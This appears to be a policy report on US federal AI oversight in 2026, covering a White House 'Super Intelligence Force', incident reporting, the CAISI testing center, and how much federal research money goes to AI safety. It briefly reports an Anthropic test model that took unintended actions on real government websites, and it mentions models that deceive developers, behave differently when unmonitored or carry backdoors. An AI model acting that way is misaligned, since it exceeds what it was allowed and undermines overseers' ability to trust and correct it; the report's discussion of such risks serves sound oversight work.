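| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | His office shares the job of setting standard tests for AI in national security |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary of defense and the Pentagon's chief technology officer | He wrote the memo behind Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk |
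| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | His agency sets hiring policy for the civil service |

The Super Intelligence Force also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Bessent's presence could help, because he and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross disagreed in the summer over the Treasury's role. Cairncross and Clayton now run a working group on the accord.

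None of the officials in this coordinating group comes from Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, the three departments that did most of the civilian work in the 2024 plan for testing models. Commerce houses CAISSI, the main civilian tester, and in June it used export controls to take Anthropic's models offline, the strongest power yet used over a model's release.

### What the force can do

Trump announced the force in a social media post, and the force adopted its own charter at its first official meeting on October 15. There is no public sign of an executive order establishing it, the charter's text, or a separate staff or budget. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it also has no statutory authority. The force therefore cannot fine a company, demand its records or overrule an agency.

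The force can still get things done through its members and its access to the president. Ferguson's commission can issue subpoenas, Michael's department can cancel contracts, and Wiles can tell a cabinet secretary what the president wants. GAO found that direct access to the president gives the leader of a joint effort more influence over other agencies. President Biden's White House AI Council worked similarly, but it had more than 100 published tasks to supervise. The force's tasks are much vaguer and include keeping America in the lead, protecting the interests of Americans, and reaching out to consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies.

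The main exception is a 120-day deadline for the force to report on AI's risks and opportunities and determine the federal government's responsibility, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) counts the 120 days from the adoption of the charter, which puts the deadline at about February 12, 2027. The report could be the force's most useful product if it specifies which agency should test models, which should receive warnings and which can restrict a release.

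According to the White House, the force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. That would be a reasonable start to a four-month review. It would be a problem if the force finished its review without discussing them, because only Congress can fill several of the gaps in federal powers over AI companies.

### The advisory council's risk report

At the October meeting, the force agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, the panel of outside advisers that Trump re-established in 2025. The council is to evaluate risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and "model control and accountability".

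These subjects are broader than those in the June order, whose benchmark measures only how well models can hack. Model control is an especially welcome addition, because CAISI had left it out of its GLM-5.2 tests and no federal process set up in 2026 had clearly assigned it to anyone.

There was no public sign of the finished report by early December, and the White House was still describing it as commissioned on November 8. The council will presumably have to deliver it before February for the force to use it. Its value will depend partly on whether the advisers estimate how likely each danger is. Another unranked list, like the ones Homeland Security received in 2024, would not help the president decide what to do first.

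Outside advisers also need access to evidence. The council could ask CAISSI for its unpublished evaluations and the NSA for its classified ones, but a report based on secret tests might have to stay partly secret.

### Reporting incidents to the government

The force's most practical project is a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Michael is in charge of building it, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. On October 9, Anthropic had disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US agencies.

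At the force's first meeting the following week, its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". The government needs to hear about such incidents quickly because, if a test model fills in forms on one agency's website, other agencies may have received similar forms without realizing that a machine sent them.

The force wants companies to confide in it, but one of its leaders is investigating two of them. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC was examining possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, which is much the same information that Michael's system would collect. Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to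 Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

If a company's engineer finds that a model has got into a stranger's database, a quick report might help the database's owner fix the vulnerability that day. But the company's lawyers may want to spend a week checking every sentence if they expect the FTC to read the report. Anthropic has another reason for caution, because the official building the system argued in March that it might sabotage military operations.

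There is no evidence that the force passes companies' reports to the FTC. Ferguson's membership also has an advantage, because the FTC can act against deceptive business practices. A company that told customers it had an independent safety auditor when it did not might be breaking the law, which could make the voluntary accord partly enforceable. The White House could reduce the conflict by publishing rules on who sees an incident report and whether the FTC can use it as evidence, so that companies at least know the risk of reporting.

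The new system also has to fit with several older ones. If a test model used an unknown software flaw to enter a hospital's network, the Treasury's clearinghouse would handle the flaw and Michael's system would handle the model's behavior. CISA might need to warn other hospitals, and CAISSI might want to test the model again. Central coordination would be a real help if it let the company send a single report to all four offices, instead of spending time on four separate reports while the flaw stayed open.

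### The absence of CISA

CISA's job is to coordinate the protection of all 16 infrastructure sectors, but it has no announced seat on the force. Geller (2026) writes in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the agency is "nowhere to be seen" in the project. Cybersecurity experts told Geller that the force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

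Their concern is well founded, because the force plans to reach out to those operators and has made infrastructure part of its risk report. A water company that has dealt with CISA for years probably has no contact in Clayton's office, and it may hesitate to describe its weaknesses to an intelligence official.

Without a seat, CISA depends on someone remembering to consult it, and it was slow to get access to Mythos in the spring, when other agencies had it. The White House might answer that CISA can still contribute, because Cairncross also deals with infrastructure companies and can bring the agency in through the accord's working group. Another committee could also be a burden for CISA, which is short of staff and still has duties under the June order.

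### CAISSI's informal reporting line

CAISSI also has no announced seat, but two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The account, which ABC News published on November 8, does not name the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI and instead pointed to the force and the advisory council's report.

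The claim is worth taking seriously because two anonymous sources support it, though both had left the government. CAISSI is still formally part of NIST, whose director was also CAISSI's acting head because CAISSI had no permanent one. If NIST and the White House gave a staff member conflicting requests, no written rule would determine which took priority.

### Influence against independence

Some people think CAISSI would benefit from closer ties to the president, and recent history supports them. Politico's list of people on the June 12 calls about Anthropic's Fable 5 includes nobody from CAISI, although the center had tested the model's safeguards. Before Commerce sent its letter, a director with regular access to Wiles might have been able to explain what the tests did and did not show.

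The argument about funding is weaker. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and OpenAI is among those asking for an increase. A White House that relied on the center's work might ask Congress for a larger budget, but an informal reporting line does not oblige anyone to ask, and Congress would still have to agree.

Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings for political reasons or to please AI companies. An official might want a harsh report on a company that had criticized the president, or a mild one on a company whose new data center he had praised. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

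There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISSI finding, and the center's May report on DeepSeek's low costs was awkward for the administration. The evidence that officials interfered with publication is much stronger, since they told CAISI in June to pause its public reports.

The two problems are connected, because outsiders can catch a distorted finding only if they can see the evidence for it. The Associated Press compares CAISSI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards. A politician who hid a bad crash test would have to explain why that car was missing from the published results. CAISSI has no complete public list of the models it tests, so outsiders would not notice if a model's results were missing.

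At the December meeting, officials and companies jointly repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may well be correct, but Reuters did not report which agency made it or how, and AI companies had an interest in the reassuring conclusion.

Access to the White House is probably worth having if CAISSI keeps control of its tests and publishes most of the results. The center could commit to its methods in advance, as it did for DeepSeek V4, and record any request to change a report. The arrangement described in November carried the risks of close ties without these protections, and it did not guarantee the center any influence.

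### The Pentagon's renamed AI office

The Pentagon has also become less open about who is responsible for its AI. Its Chief Digital and AI Office, a founding member of the TRAINS Taskforce, became the Super Intelligence Office after Trump's order on terminology. The office then redesigned its website and removed basic details about its priorities and structure. By late November, its leadership page listed only the head of the office, Cameron Stanley, and his principal deputy, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

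Spokespeople would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI software for command and intelligence. An anonymous source told Vincent the program's director had left that post and several other senior positions were empty. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, acknowledged that reorganizing was normal but said who runs Maven "isn't a minor detail".

Earlier versions of the office's site named more officials. An order to change what the government calls AI did not require the office to remove their names, though there can be good reasons to keep some military names private. Companies, members of Congress and other agencies now have a harder time finding out whom to ask when one of these systems goes wrong. Stanley said the office's programs would continue without interruption.

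## The balance between capability and safety in federal research funding

CAISI and the NSA can test a model only for dangers that someone knows how to measure, so the government's ability to assess AI depends partly on the research it funds. Federal agencies put an estimated $4.2 billion into AI research in fiscal year 2025. They do not publish how much of that went to safety research, and outside estimates can range from about 1% to 10%, depending mostly on what counts as safety.

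### What agencies spend on AI research

The fullest figures come from NITRD, the program that coordinates federal research on computing and networks. Its *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), published in May, covers three fiscal years, each starting in October of the previous calendar year. The table's figures, in millions of dollars, combine research mainly about AI with AI-related work in other fields. The table lists the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military research, separately from the rest of the Defense Department.

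| Agency | 2024, actual | 2025, estimated | 2026, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 1,270 | 1,265 | 748 |
| NSF | 825 | 890 | 517 |
| Energy Department | 468 | 646 | 531 |
| Defense Department without DARPA | 483 | 531 | 394 |
| DARPA | 322 | 324 | 242 |
| NIST | 52 | 56 | 54 |
| All others | 491 | 481 | 337 |
| **Total** (rows may not add up because of rounding) | **3,911** | **4,191** | **2,823** |
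| Defense Department share of the total | 806 | 855 | 636 |
| Civilian agencies' share of the total | 3,106 | 3,337 | 2,187 |

The civilian row includes $86 million in 2025 for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons, so the defense share is a little higher than the table shows.

The National Institutes of Health spend the most on AI, but about three-quarters of their 2025 total went to AI-related work in other fields, mostly the management and analysis of large data sets. A project that uses machine learning to find patterns in patients' records may be excellent medical research but not add much to our understanding of AI.

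The 2026 column shows President Trump's request, which was a third less than the 2025 estimate. Congress rejected most of the cuts. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* finds that all five agencies it covers got more than he requested, though defense research funding largely matched the request. He requested $3.9 billion for NSF and Congress provided $8.75 billion, according to *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, a comparison by the engineering society ASME. Civilian agencies therefore probably had much more for AI research in 2026 than the table's $2.2 billion, but NITRD has not published a total based on enacted budgets.

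NIST is one of the few agencies with an AI spending figure set in law. Congress told it to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI in 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks spending bills.

For 2027 the president again asked for about $4 billion for NSF. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) sets aside $655 million of that, or about a sixth, for AI. NIST (2026) plans to protect its AI work even though its laboratory budget faces a cut from $844 million to $729 million, and a slightly larger cut under a House bill. At both agencies, AI would fare better than other research.

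AI is still a small part of what the government spends on research. The Congressional Research Service put the president's research request for 2026 at $181.4 billion, 62% of it for defense. The $2.8 billion for AI was about 1.6% of the total.

### Why the budget has no line for safety

NITRD divides computing research into 12 areas, including AI, robotics, cybersecurity and large-scale data, but safety is not one of them. An agency files each project under its main subject, then estimates how much of its work in the other 11 areas also concerns AI. NITRD adds that estimate to the amount filed under AI to get the total for AI.

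Safety research can fall under several budget categories. NITRD's supplement to the 2025 budget places research on flaws in an AI system's goals under AI, research on robots under robotics, and most security research under cybersecurity. If a university got one grant to stop a chatbot from helping with cyberattacks and another to make a warehouse robot halt when its cameras fail, the first would probably count as AI and the second as robotics, with some fraction of the second added to the AI total. A reader could not pick out either grant from the tables.

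DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception program developed defenses against inputs designed to fool AI systems, such as doctored images. When the program ended, DARPA cited its end as one reason for lower spending in two areas, AI and large-scale data.

The 2026 supplement describes six priorities within the AI area. One, the security and resilience of AI systems, includes research on making systems easier to interpret, control and steer, but it also includes defending against AI-driven cyberattacks. Another covers standards and evaluation. Neither of these two priorities has a dollar figure.

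NITRD's *FY2025 IWG Priorities and Associated Programs/Activities* (2024) sorts programs by research priority and describes each in one line, without a budget. Its categories could help, but the funding figures are in the other document, and nobody outside government can easily match the two.

Even the AI totals vary widely by source, and official documents disagree on whether the president's 2026 request would raise or cut AI funding at NSF. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of NSF's 2026 budget request, shows the agency's AI funding rising slightly, from $636 million in 2024 to $655 million in 2026. NITRD shows it falling 37% over the same period, from $825 million to $517 million. NSF warns that its figure may overlap with other topics.

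The Energy Department's figures changed almost as much. NITRD's 2025 supplement listed about $183 million for the department's 2024 AI research, excluding its nuclear security branch, and the 2026 supplement listed $408 million. Some of the difference may be money that arrived later, but such a large change in a year already under way suggests that officials also changed what they counted.

### Safety in the national research plans

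The national plans for AI research have included safety since the first one, which the Obama administration published in 2016. The fourth of its seven strategies was to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. It called for research on explaining a system's decisions, checking that the system behaves as intended, protecting it from attack and, in the long term, keeping its goals in line with human values. Two related strategies covered the ethical, legal and social effects of AI and ways to measure AI with standards and benchmarks.

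The first Trump administration kept all seven strategies in its 2019 update and added an eighth on partnerships with companies. The Biden administration added a ninth in 2023, on international cooperation, and mentioned existential risk from artificial general intelligence among the long-term dangers. Three administrations with quite different views of AI agreed that the government should pay for safety research, but none of their plans set a budget for it.

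NITRD says its accounting aligns AI spending with the strategies in the 2019 plan, one of which covered safety. But the published tables break spending down by agency and computing area, so they don't show a total for safety.

Under the three-year rule, the next plan was due in May 2026. OSTP asked the public for ideas in April 2025. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that the new research plan prioritize interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a model within limits even if it tries to get around them) and robustness (working reliably when inputs are unusual or malicious). *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that OSTP still had to produce an AI plan, possibly this one.

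Agencies get more immediate direction from yearly memos on research priorities. The White House (2025) put AI first in its memo for the 2027 budget and stressed fundamental research into new kinds of AI. The Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* (2026) adds that two White House documents from the summer of 2026 could change which scientists and projects get federal money. A research group planning a five-year safety project might also want the longer plan.

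OSTP has to coordinate all of this with very little money of its own. The administration asked for $7.965 million for the office in 2027, the same as in the two previous years, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

### Programs whose purpose is safety

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program is the clearest example of a federal program devoted to AI safety. It paid university teams to find ways to guarantee that systems built with machine learning stay safe, including in situations their designers did not foresee. NSF ran it with Open Philanthropy, a private foundation, and the first awards in 2023 came to $10.9 million, equal to about 1.4% of NSF's AI spending that year.

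NSF also leads the National AI Research Institutes, which usually get about $20 million each over five years. Two of them show how broad the term "trustworthy AI" is. The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society, which NSF and NIST set up at the University of Maryland and partner universities in 2023, studies how to involve the public in the design of AI and when people should trust it. An older institute at the University of Oklahoma works on trustworthy AI for weather and ocean forecasting. Both do useful work, since forecasters, for example, need to know when a storm model is likely to be wrong. But neither focuses mainly on whether a frontier model could escape human control.

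Together, the institutes received $118.5 million in 2023 and $69 million in 2024, and the Biden administration requested $72.3 million for 2025. Most of the institutes work on applications such as farming and education.

The shift of AI funding between fields in NSF's 2026 request may matter more than the total. AI funding for the computer science directorate, which ran the safe-systems program, would have fallen from $342 million in 2024 to $285 million. Biology would have risen from $20 million to $50 million and the earth sciences from $2 million to $24 million. NSF still lists explainability and robustness among its research topics, but scientists applying AI to biology or the earth sciences are less likely to study those topics for their own sake.

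DARPA has funded safety research for years because an unreliable weapon endangers the side using it. Its Assured Autonomy program worked on ways to show that vehicles and other machines that learn would stay safe as they changed. That program and the one on deception had both finished by the time of the 2025 budget request. DARPA said the completion of these and three other programs would lower its core AI spending by $32.8 million. One of the other three, Machine Common Sense, aimed to make AI more capable, so the cut did not fall on safety alone. DARPA has since started a program to build a team that attacks military AI systems to find their weak points.

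The AI Action Plan recommended that DARPA lead a program on AI interpretability, control and robustness, together with CAISI and NSF. This would use each agency well, since DARPA is good at running ambitious projects, NSF knows the university researchers, and CAISI can test the results on real models. The plan did not give the program a budget or a deadline.

The Energy Department's nuclear security branch requested the largest identifiable sum, an extra $30 million for 2025 to start building computing facilities where its staff could test attacks and defenses on a wide range of commercial and open-source AI systems. The money was more for equipment than for new ideas, but testing many large models requires a lot of computers.

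### How the Genesis Mission compares

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which dates from November 24, 2025, according to *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, aims to speed up scientific discovery. NSF is helping with laboratories that run their own experiments and with very large data sets for training AI on scientific problems. Most of this work is capability research, because success would mean AI that can do more science.

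In July 2026, science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress that the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science, according to Scientific American (2026). That is more than 160 times what the nuclear security branch wanted for its test facilities. It also exceeds NITRD's total for all AI research in 2025, so the pledge must either include work that NITRD does not count or require moving a lot of money between subjects. Kratsios said the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, in a year when overall research funding would fall.

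The comparison is a bit unfair to the mission, because much of a scientific AI platform is computers and data, which cost more than a team of safety researchers. A tool that designs better batteries might also do a lot of good, and some of the same computers could run safety tests. But an AI system that can plan and carry out chemistry experiments needs safeguards, and NSF's summary of its part of the mission doesn't mention research on them.

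### Calculating the safety share

The Biden administration requested $3,316 million for AI research for 2025. That request is the best published portfolio for an estimate because NITRD explained most of the large changes agency by agency. The estimate uses two definitions of safety research. The narrow one covers alignment, control and the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, and the broad one adds security, reliability and fairness.

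| Part of the 2025 request | Millions of dollars | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security branch: facilities for testing AI systems | 30.0 | Yes | Yes |
| NIST: all of its AI research | 94.8 | Yes, generously | Yes |
| All agencies: AI-related research on cybersecurity and privacy | 93.5 | No | Yes |
| Energy Department: increase for trustworthy AI and related work | 28.8 | No | Yes |
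| **Total** | | **124.8** | **247.1** |
| **Share of $3,316 million** | | **3.8%** | **7.5%** |

NIST is the largest source of uncertainty in the narrow figure. It does a lot of work on measuring AI, but much of that work concerns accuracy or technical standards. Leaving NIST out reduces the narrow share to 0.9%. The true share is probably between 0.9% and the narrow figure, since NIST housed the AI Safety Institute at the time.

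The broad figure includes some money that does not belong in it. Part of the $93.5 million would have paid for using AI to protect ordinary networks rather than for securing AI itself. The Energy Department's $28.8 million also covered scientific computing and student fellowships.

But the table omits safety research that agencies did not itemize, especially at NSF and DARPA, which together requested $1,004 million. If a tenth of that money met the broad definition, the broad share would rise to 10.5%. Another year of NSF's safe-systems program, at about $10 million, would add only 0.3 percentage points to either share.

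NIST's total includes some funding for fairness research, and NSF's grants probably do too, but no figure separates it from the rest.

A request is also better evidence of an administration's intentions than of actual funding. NIST requested $94.8 million and received an estimated $55.5 million, barely more than the year before. The nuclear security branch received $85.5 million for AI research, more than the $63.6 million it requested, though NITRD does not report how much went to the test facilities.

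President Trump's 2026 budget request did not clearly favor either capability or safety. AI-related research on cybersecurity and privacy would have fallen by two-thirds, compared with a third for AI research overall, but one health research agency accounted for about half of the cybersecurity and privacy cut. The AI budgets of NIST and the nuclear security branch would have stayed nearly level, so the safety share might have risen under the narrow definition.

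### What reviewers have recommended

The best-known spending target covered AI research as a whole. In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created to advise on AI and defense, recommended doubling civilian AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. A bipartisan group of senators endorsed the same sum in 2024. SCSP (2024), a policy group that continues the commission's work, similarly argued for more public money, citing China's growing spending on research and subsidies for computing power.

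GAO noted that the 2023 request included $1.8 billion for civilian AI research. The 2026 request was about $2.2 billion, or 7% of the $32 billion target. Reaching the target would have required thousands more good researchers in five years, many of whom AI companies also wanted to hire. It was probably never realistic, but civilian research funding fell short of even the first couple of doublings.

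The commission wanted reliable AI and better testing, but it did not reserve a percentage for safety. In 2024 a group of prominent scientists outside government, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called on large AI companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A third of the 2025 federal total would have been $1.4 billion, several times the spending that meets even the broad definition.

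Most of the recent official advice has been about US leadership in AI. In May 2026, GAO published a method for comparing American AI with that of other countries. The method covers research, skilled workers, governance and the economy, according to a summary by Legis1, a service that follows Congress. GAO made no recommendations. An analyst could use the method to compare countries' safety research, but would face the same lack of data.

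The coming change of control in the House may produce firmer instructions on spending. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026) reports that Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to chair the science committee, wants laws that are "more prescriptive on how money is spent". She accuses the administration of withholding money that Congress gave to NSF and other agencies. She wants to protect science funding in general, but the same approach could protect safety research. She also expects bipartisan legislation to be harder on AI than on quantum technology or fusion.

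### The case for a fixed safety share

A fixed share would guard against the usual way safety research loses funding. Capability research has obvious supporters, since a company, a general or a hospital can describe what a better model would do for them. The benefit of safety research is often an accident that does not happen, so fewer people lobby for it. When a budget falls, an agency may cut the small safety program first because fewer people will complain.

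A fixed share would also give researchers some stability. NSF's safe-systems program invited proposals in 2023 and early 2024. A doctoral student takes five or six years to train, so a professor who is unsure whether a program will exist next year may choose a different subject for the student.

If Congress required agencies to spend 10% of their AI research funding on safety, they could meet the target by relabeling grants. The Energy Department's 2024 figures changed substantially between two reports, and "trustworthy AI" already covers work ranging from weather forecasts to court decisions. A fixed share would also rise and fall with the budget. Ten percent of AI research funding would have been $419 million in 2025 but only $282 million under the 2026 request. A minimum in dollars, like the one Congress gave NIST for AI, would protect safety research better when budgets fall.

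Many researchers think the distinction between capability and safety research is artificial. A model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and more useful, and a method for seeing why a model made a mistake can help a company improve the model. Splitting such a project between a safety budget and a capability budget would mostly add paperwork.

This is a good argument against classifying every grant as either capability or safety research. It is a weaker argument against reserving any money for safety, because some safety research has little commercial use. Testing whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent does not improve the product. Nor does studying whether a model behaves differently when it appears to be unmonitored, at least until that behavior causes a problem. A fixed share of funding would make most sense for this kind of research, which the market is least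 likely to support.

**Companies should pay for AI safety research.** They have far more money than NSF, they create the risks, and their staff can work directly on the newest models. Taxpayers could reasonably ask why they should pay to make a private product safe. Some safety work, such as checking a model before release, is clearly the companies' job.

A company decides what it studies and publishes. It has little reason to pay for research that might show its main product is unsafe, or to share a safety method that gives it an advantage. University researchers can publish embarrassing results more freely. The government also needs experts who don't work for the companies, or CAISSI will have nobody to hire. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* (2026) argues that private capital cannot replace public money for research in general, especially basic research. The government could ask companies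 to share the cost, as it did with a foundation for the safe-systems program.

The administration argues mainly that America is safer if it stays ahead. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) states that leadership in science and technology "is itself a national security objective". If American companies build the most capable models, American agencies can test them before a rival has anything similar, and defenders can use them to fix their networks first. A country that fell behind might have to live with AI whose makers did not care about its safety.

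This argument has some merit, as the early release of Mythos to network defenders showed, but it covers some dangers much better than others. A lead over China doesn't give anyone a way to control a model that deceives its developers, and the leading country will probably face that problem first. A lead could provide time to solve it, which is a reason to fund safety research during that time. Capability and safety research hardly compete for money at this scale, since doubling the $125 million in the generous narrow estimate would have cost less than 4% of the 2025 AI request.

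Congress would need to know what share of federal AI research funding currently goes to safety before setting a new one. NITRD has already solved a similar problem for advanced wireless research, which is part of a larger communications category. Each agency reports its wireless spending separately, and NITRD publishes the figures in their own table. NITRD could do the same for AI safety if agencies agreed on how to define it, with separate columns for the narrow and broad definitions.

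## Proposals to fund CAISI and give it a basis in law

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for 2026. Most reviewers and legislators who have looked at the center want it to have more money and a basis in law. They disagree about how much money it needs, how much power it should have over companies, and which department should house it.

### A budget of $10 million or $15 million

CAISI's appropriation for fiscal year 2026 was up to $10 million. The center also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. Adding half of the loan to the appropriation gives about $15 million for 2026, the figure the Institute for Progress, a think tank, uses in its study of the center's costs.

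Press reports differ on how far CAISI lags behind Britain's AI Security Institute because they use different figures for CAISI's funding. The Associated Press used the $10 million appropriation and found the British budget about eight times as large. Transformer used $15 million and found it almost six times as large. Both ratios are consistent with a British budget of about $85 million a year, which is 8.5 times $10 million and 5.7 times $15 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

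The loan covered CAISI only through fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. Unless Congress or the Commerce Department has provided new money, the comparison with $10 million is now more useful. CAISI may also have to repay the loan out of later budgets. Representative Zoe Lofgren offered an amendment in June on appropriations and the "reimbursement of loans" but withdrew it, according to the House Science Committee.

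### What the AI Action Plan's tasks would cost

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends many tasks for CAISI, including testing American and Chinese models for national security risks, looking for hidden backdoors in foreign models, working with DARPA on interpretability and control, and helping to set up the information-sharing center for infrastructure companies. These are only recommendations, so CAISI is not legally required to carry them out.

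The Institute for Progress sorted these tasks and those that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had assigned into four areas of work, then estimated the annual cost of staffing each area properly. It assumed that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, based on a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs. The last column below divides each estimate by $350,000.

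| Area of work | Annual cost | Staff this would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI progress and run the tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| **Total** | **$52.0 million** | **About 150** |

The estimate then adds one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, and 10% for other overhead. Outside contracts add 10% of the result, and computing power 8%. These steps give a total of $74 million to $79 million, slightly less than the institute's headline figure of $84 million. That figure probably includes more leaders and support staff than the ratios suggest.

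Developing tests is the most expensive area because nobody yet knows how to do some of it well. The institute calls finding backdoors an open research problem and thinks CAISI could usefully hire many more people to work on it. It budgets for few people to measure models' general abilities, which companies already do well. It also expects the Energy Department and Homeland Security to share the work on weapons tests, so those departments would pay part of the total cost.

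If competition with AI companies for staff raised the average cost of an employee to $450,000, the total would rise from $84 million to about $108 million. The estimate for computing, less than $6 million, could also be too low, because a careful test of a hacking agent may need many attempts at every task, and CAISI would have to repeat the test for each new model.

The institute also priced a smaller version of the center at $26 million. This version could run basic tests on new models and write basic standards, but it could not work with DARPA or add AI incidents to industry's response standards, and it would have little time for the information-sharing center. President Trump's request for 2027 was $27 million, close to the cost of this smaller version. Officials prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

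The institute compares $84 million with the price of one F-35 fighter jet to show that the sum is modest. It also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave AI testing the same share of its budget as Britain does. That figure looks too high, because federal spending is roughly four times British government spending, which would put the equivalent at about $340 million.

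Congress could appropriate the money. It could also pass the EPIC Act, a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work. Without action by Congress, NIST could move money from its main research account, about 70% of which is flexible, though the president has proposed cutting NIST's laboratories. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-time expenses, usually worth tens of millions of dollars a year.

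Other agencies could also buy tests from CAISI under an existing law, the Economy Act. For example, the Treasury might pay for tests of how well models can attack banks. The institute calls such measures piecemeal, and they wouldn't raise enough to fund even the smaller version of the center. But agencies would have a reason to use CAISI's results if they had paid for them.

### Preparing for surprises

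Money is only part of what Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, recommend. Their November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, argues that the government needs three capacities:

- **Situational awareness** means noticing new AI risks early. The authors want CAISI to be the lead agency for AI risks, with enough money for the job, and want Congress to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. They also want OSTP and CAISI to plan for mandatory testing in case companies stop cooperating.
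- **Policy agility** means being able to change the rules quickly. OSTP and the National Security Council would lead a working group of agencies that prepares plans for particular dangers and reports regularly to Congress.
- **Incident response** means limiting the damage when something goes wrong. CISA would update its emergency plans with help from AI companies, agencies and companies would rehearse together, and someone would review each serious incident afterward.

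The hurried meeting with bank chiefs about Mythos in April 2026 and the sudden restriction of Fable 5 in June support much of this. A plan written in advance for "a public model with a weakness in its safeguards" could have settled who should check the evidence and what could be done short of cutting off every foreign user. Of the nine recommendations, the review of incidents would probably cost the least, and it could begin with the Fable 5 restriction.

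It is less clear how CAISI could be the lead agency for AI risks while OSTP and the National Security Council led the working group on the same subject. A sensible division would have CAISI assess what a model can do and the White House decide how to respond. But CAISI's tests had little visible influence on the June 2026 decisions, and naming it the lead agency would not by itself require anyone to wait for its findings.

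### How the sums compare

| Proposal or budget | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Congress's 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million |
| Representative Ted Lieu's bill | $10 million, for 2027 only |
| 2026 appropriation plus half of the loan | About $15 million |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million |
| Institute for Progress, smaller version | $26 million |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million |
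| Institute for Progress, full version | $84 million |
| Britain's institute, as the press comparisons imply | About $85 million |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million, plus fees |

The bills authorize funding, which means they approve a program and set an amount for it. The center would receive no money until Congress also passed an appropriation. The $100 million would fund less of CAISI's present work than it seems, because the center would also have to license auditors and review companies' incident reports, and the $84 million estimate does not cover those tasks.

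### The AI Security and Innovation Act

The bill that has made the most progress would put the existing center into law and change little else. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), from Republican Representative Jay Obernolte, would rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it inside NIST. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 on June 25.

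Under the bill as introduced, the center would test American and foreign models, sign voluntary agreements with developers and publish a definition of the frontier systems it covers. It would have no power to regulate. No agency at any level of government could regulate a developer using information that developer gave the center. The center's legal basis would expire after five years.

Two clauses could matter more than the money. They would require the White House to include the center's director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy, and let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and OSTP. This would give the center a legal claim to a seat on the Super Intelligence Force. Its claim to join hurried phone calls like those of June 12 would be weaker, because officials could say that a call was not an "interagency process".

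The other clause lets the director publish the center's evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". A director could have cited it in June 2026, when administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports. But the protection is weak, because the commerce secretary appoints the director and could choose someone who preferred not to publish.

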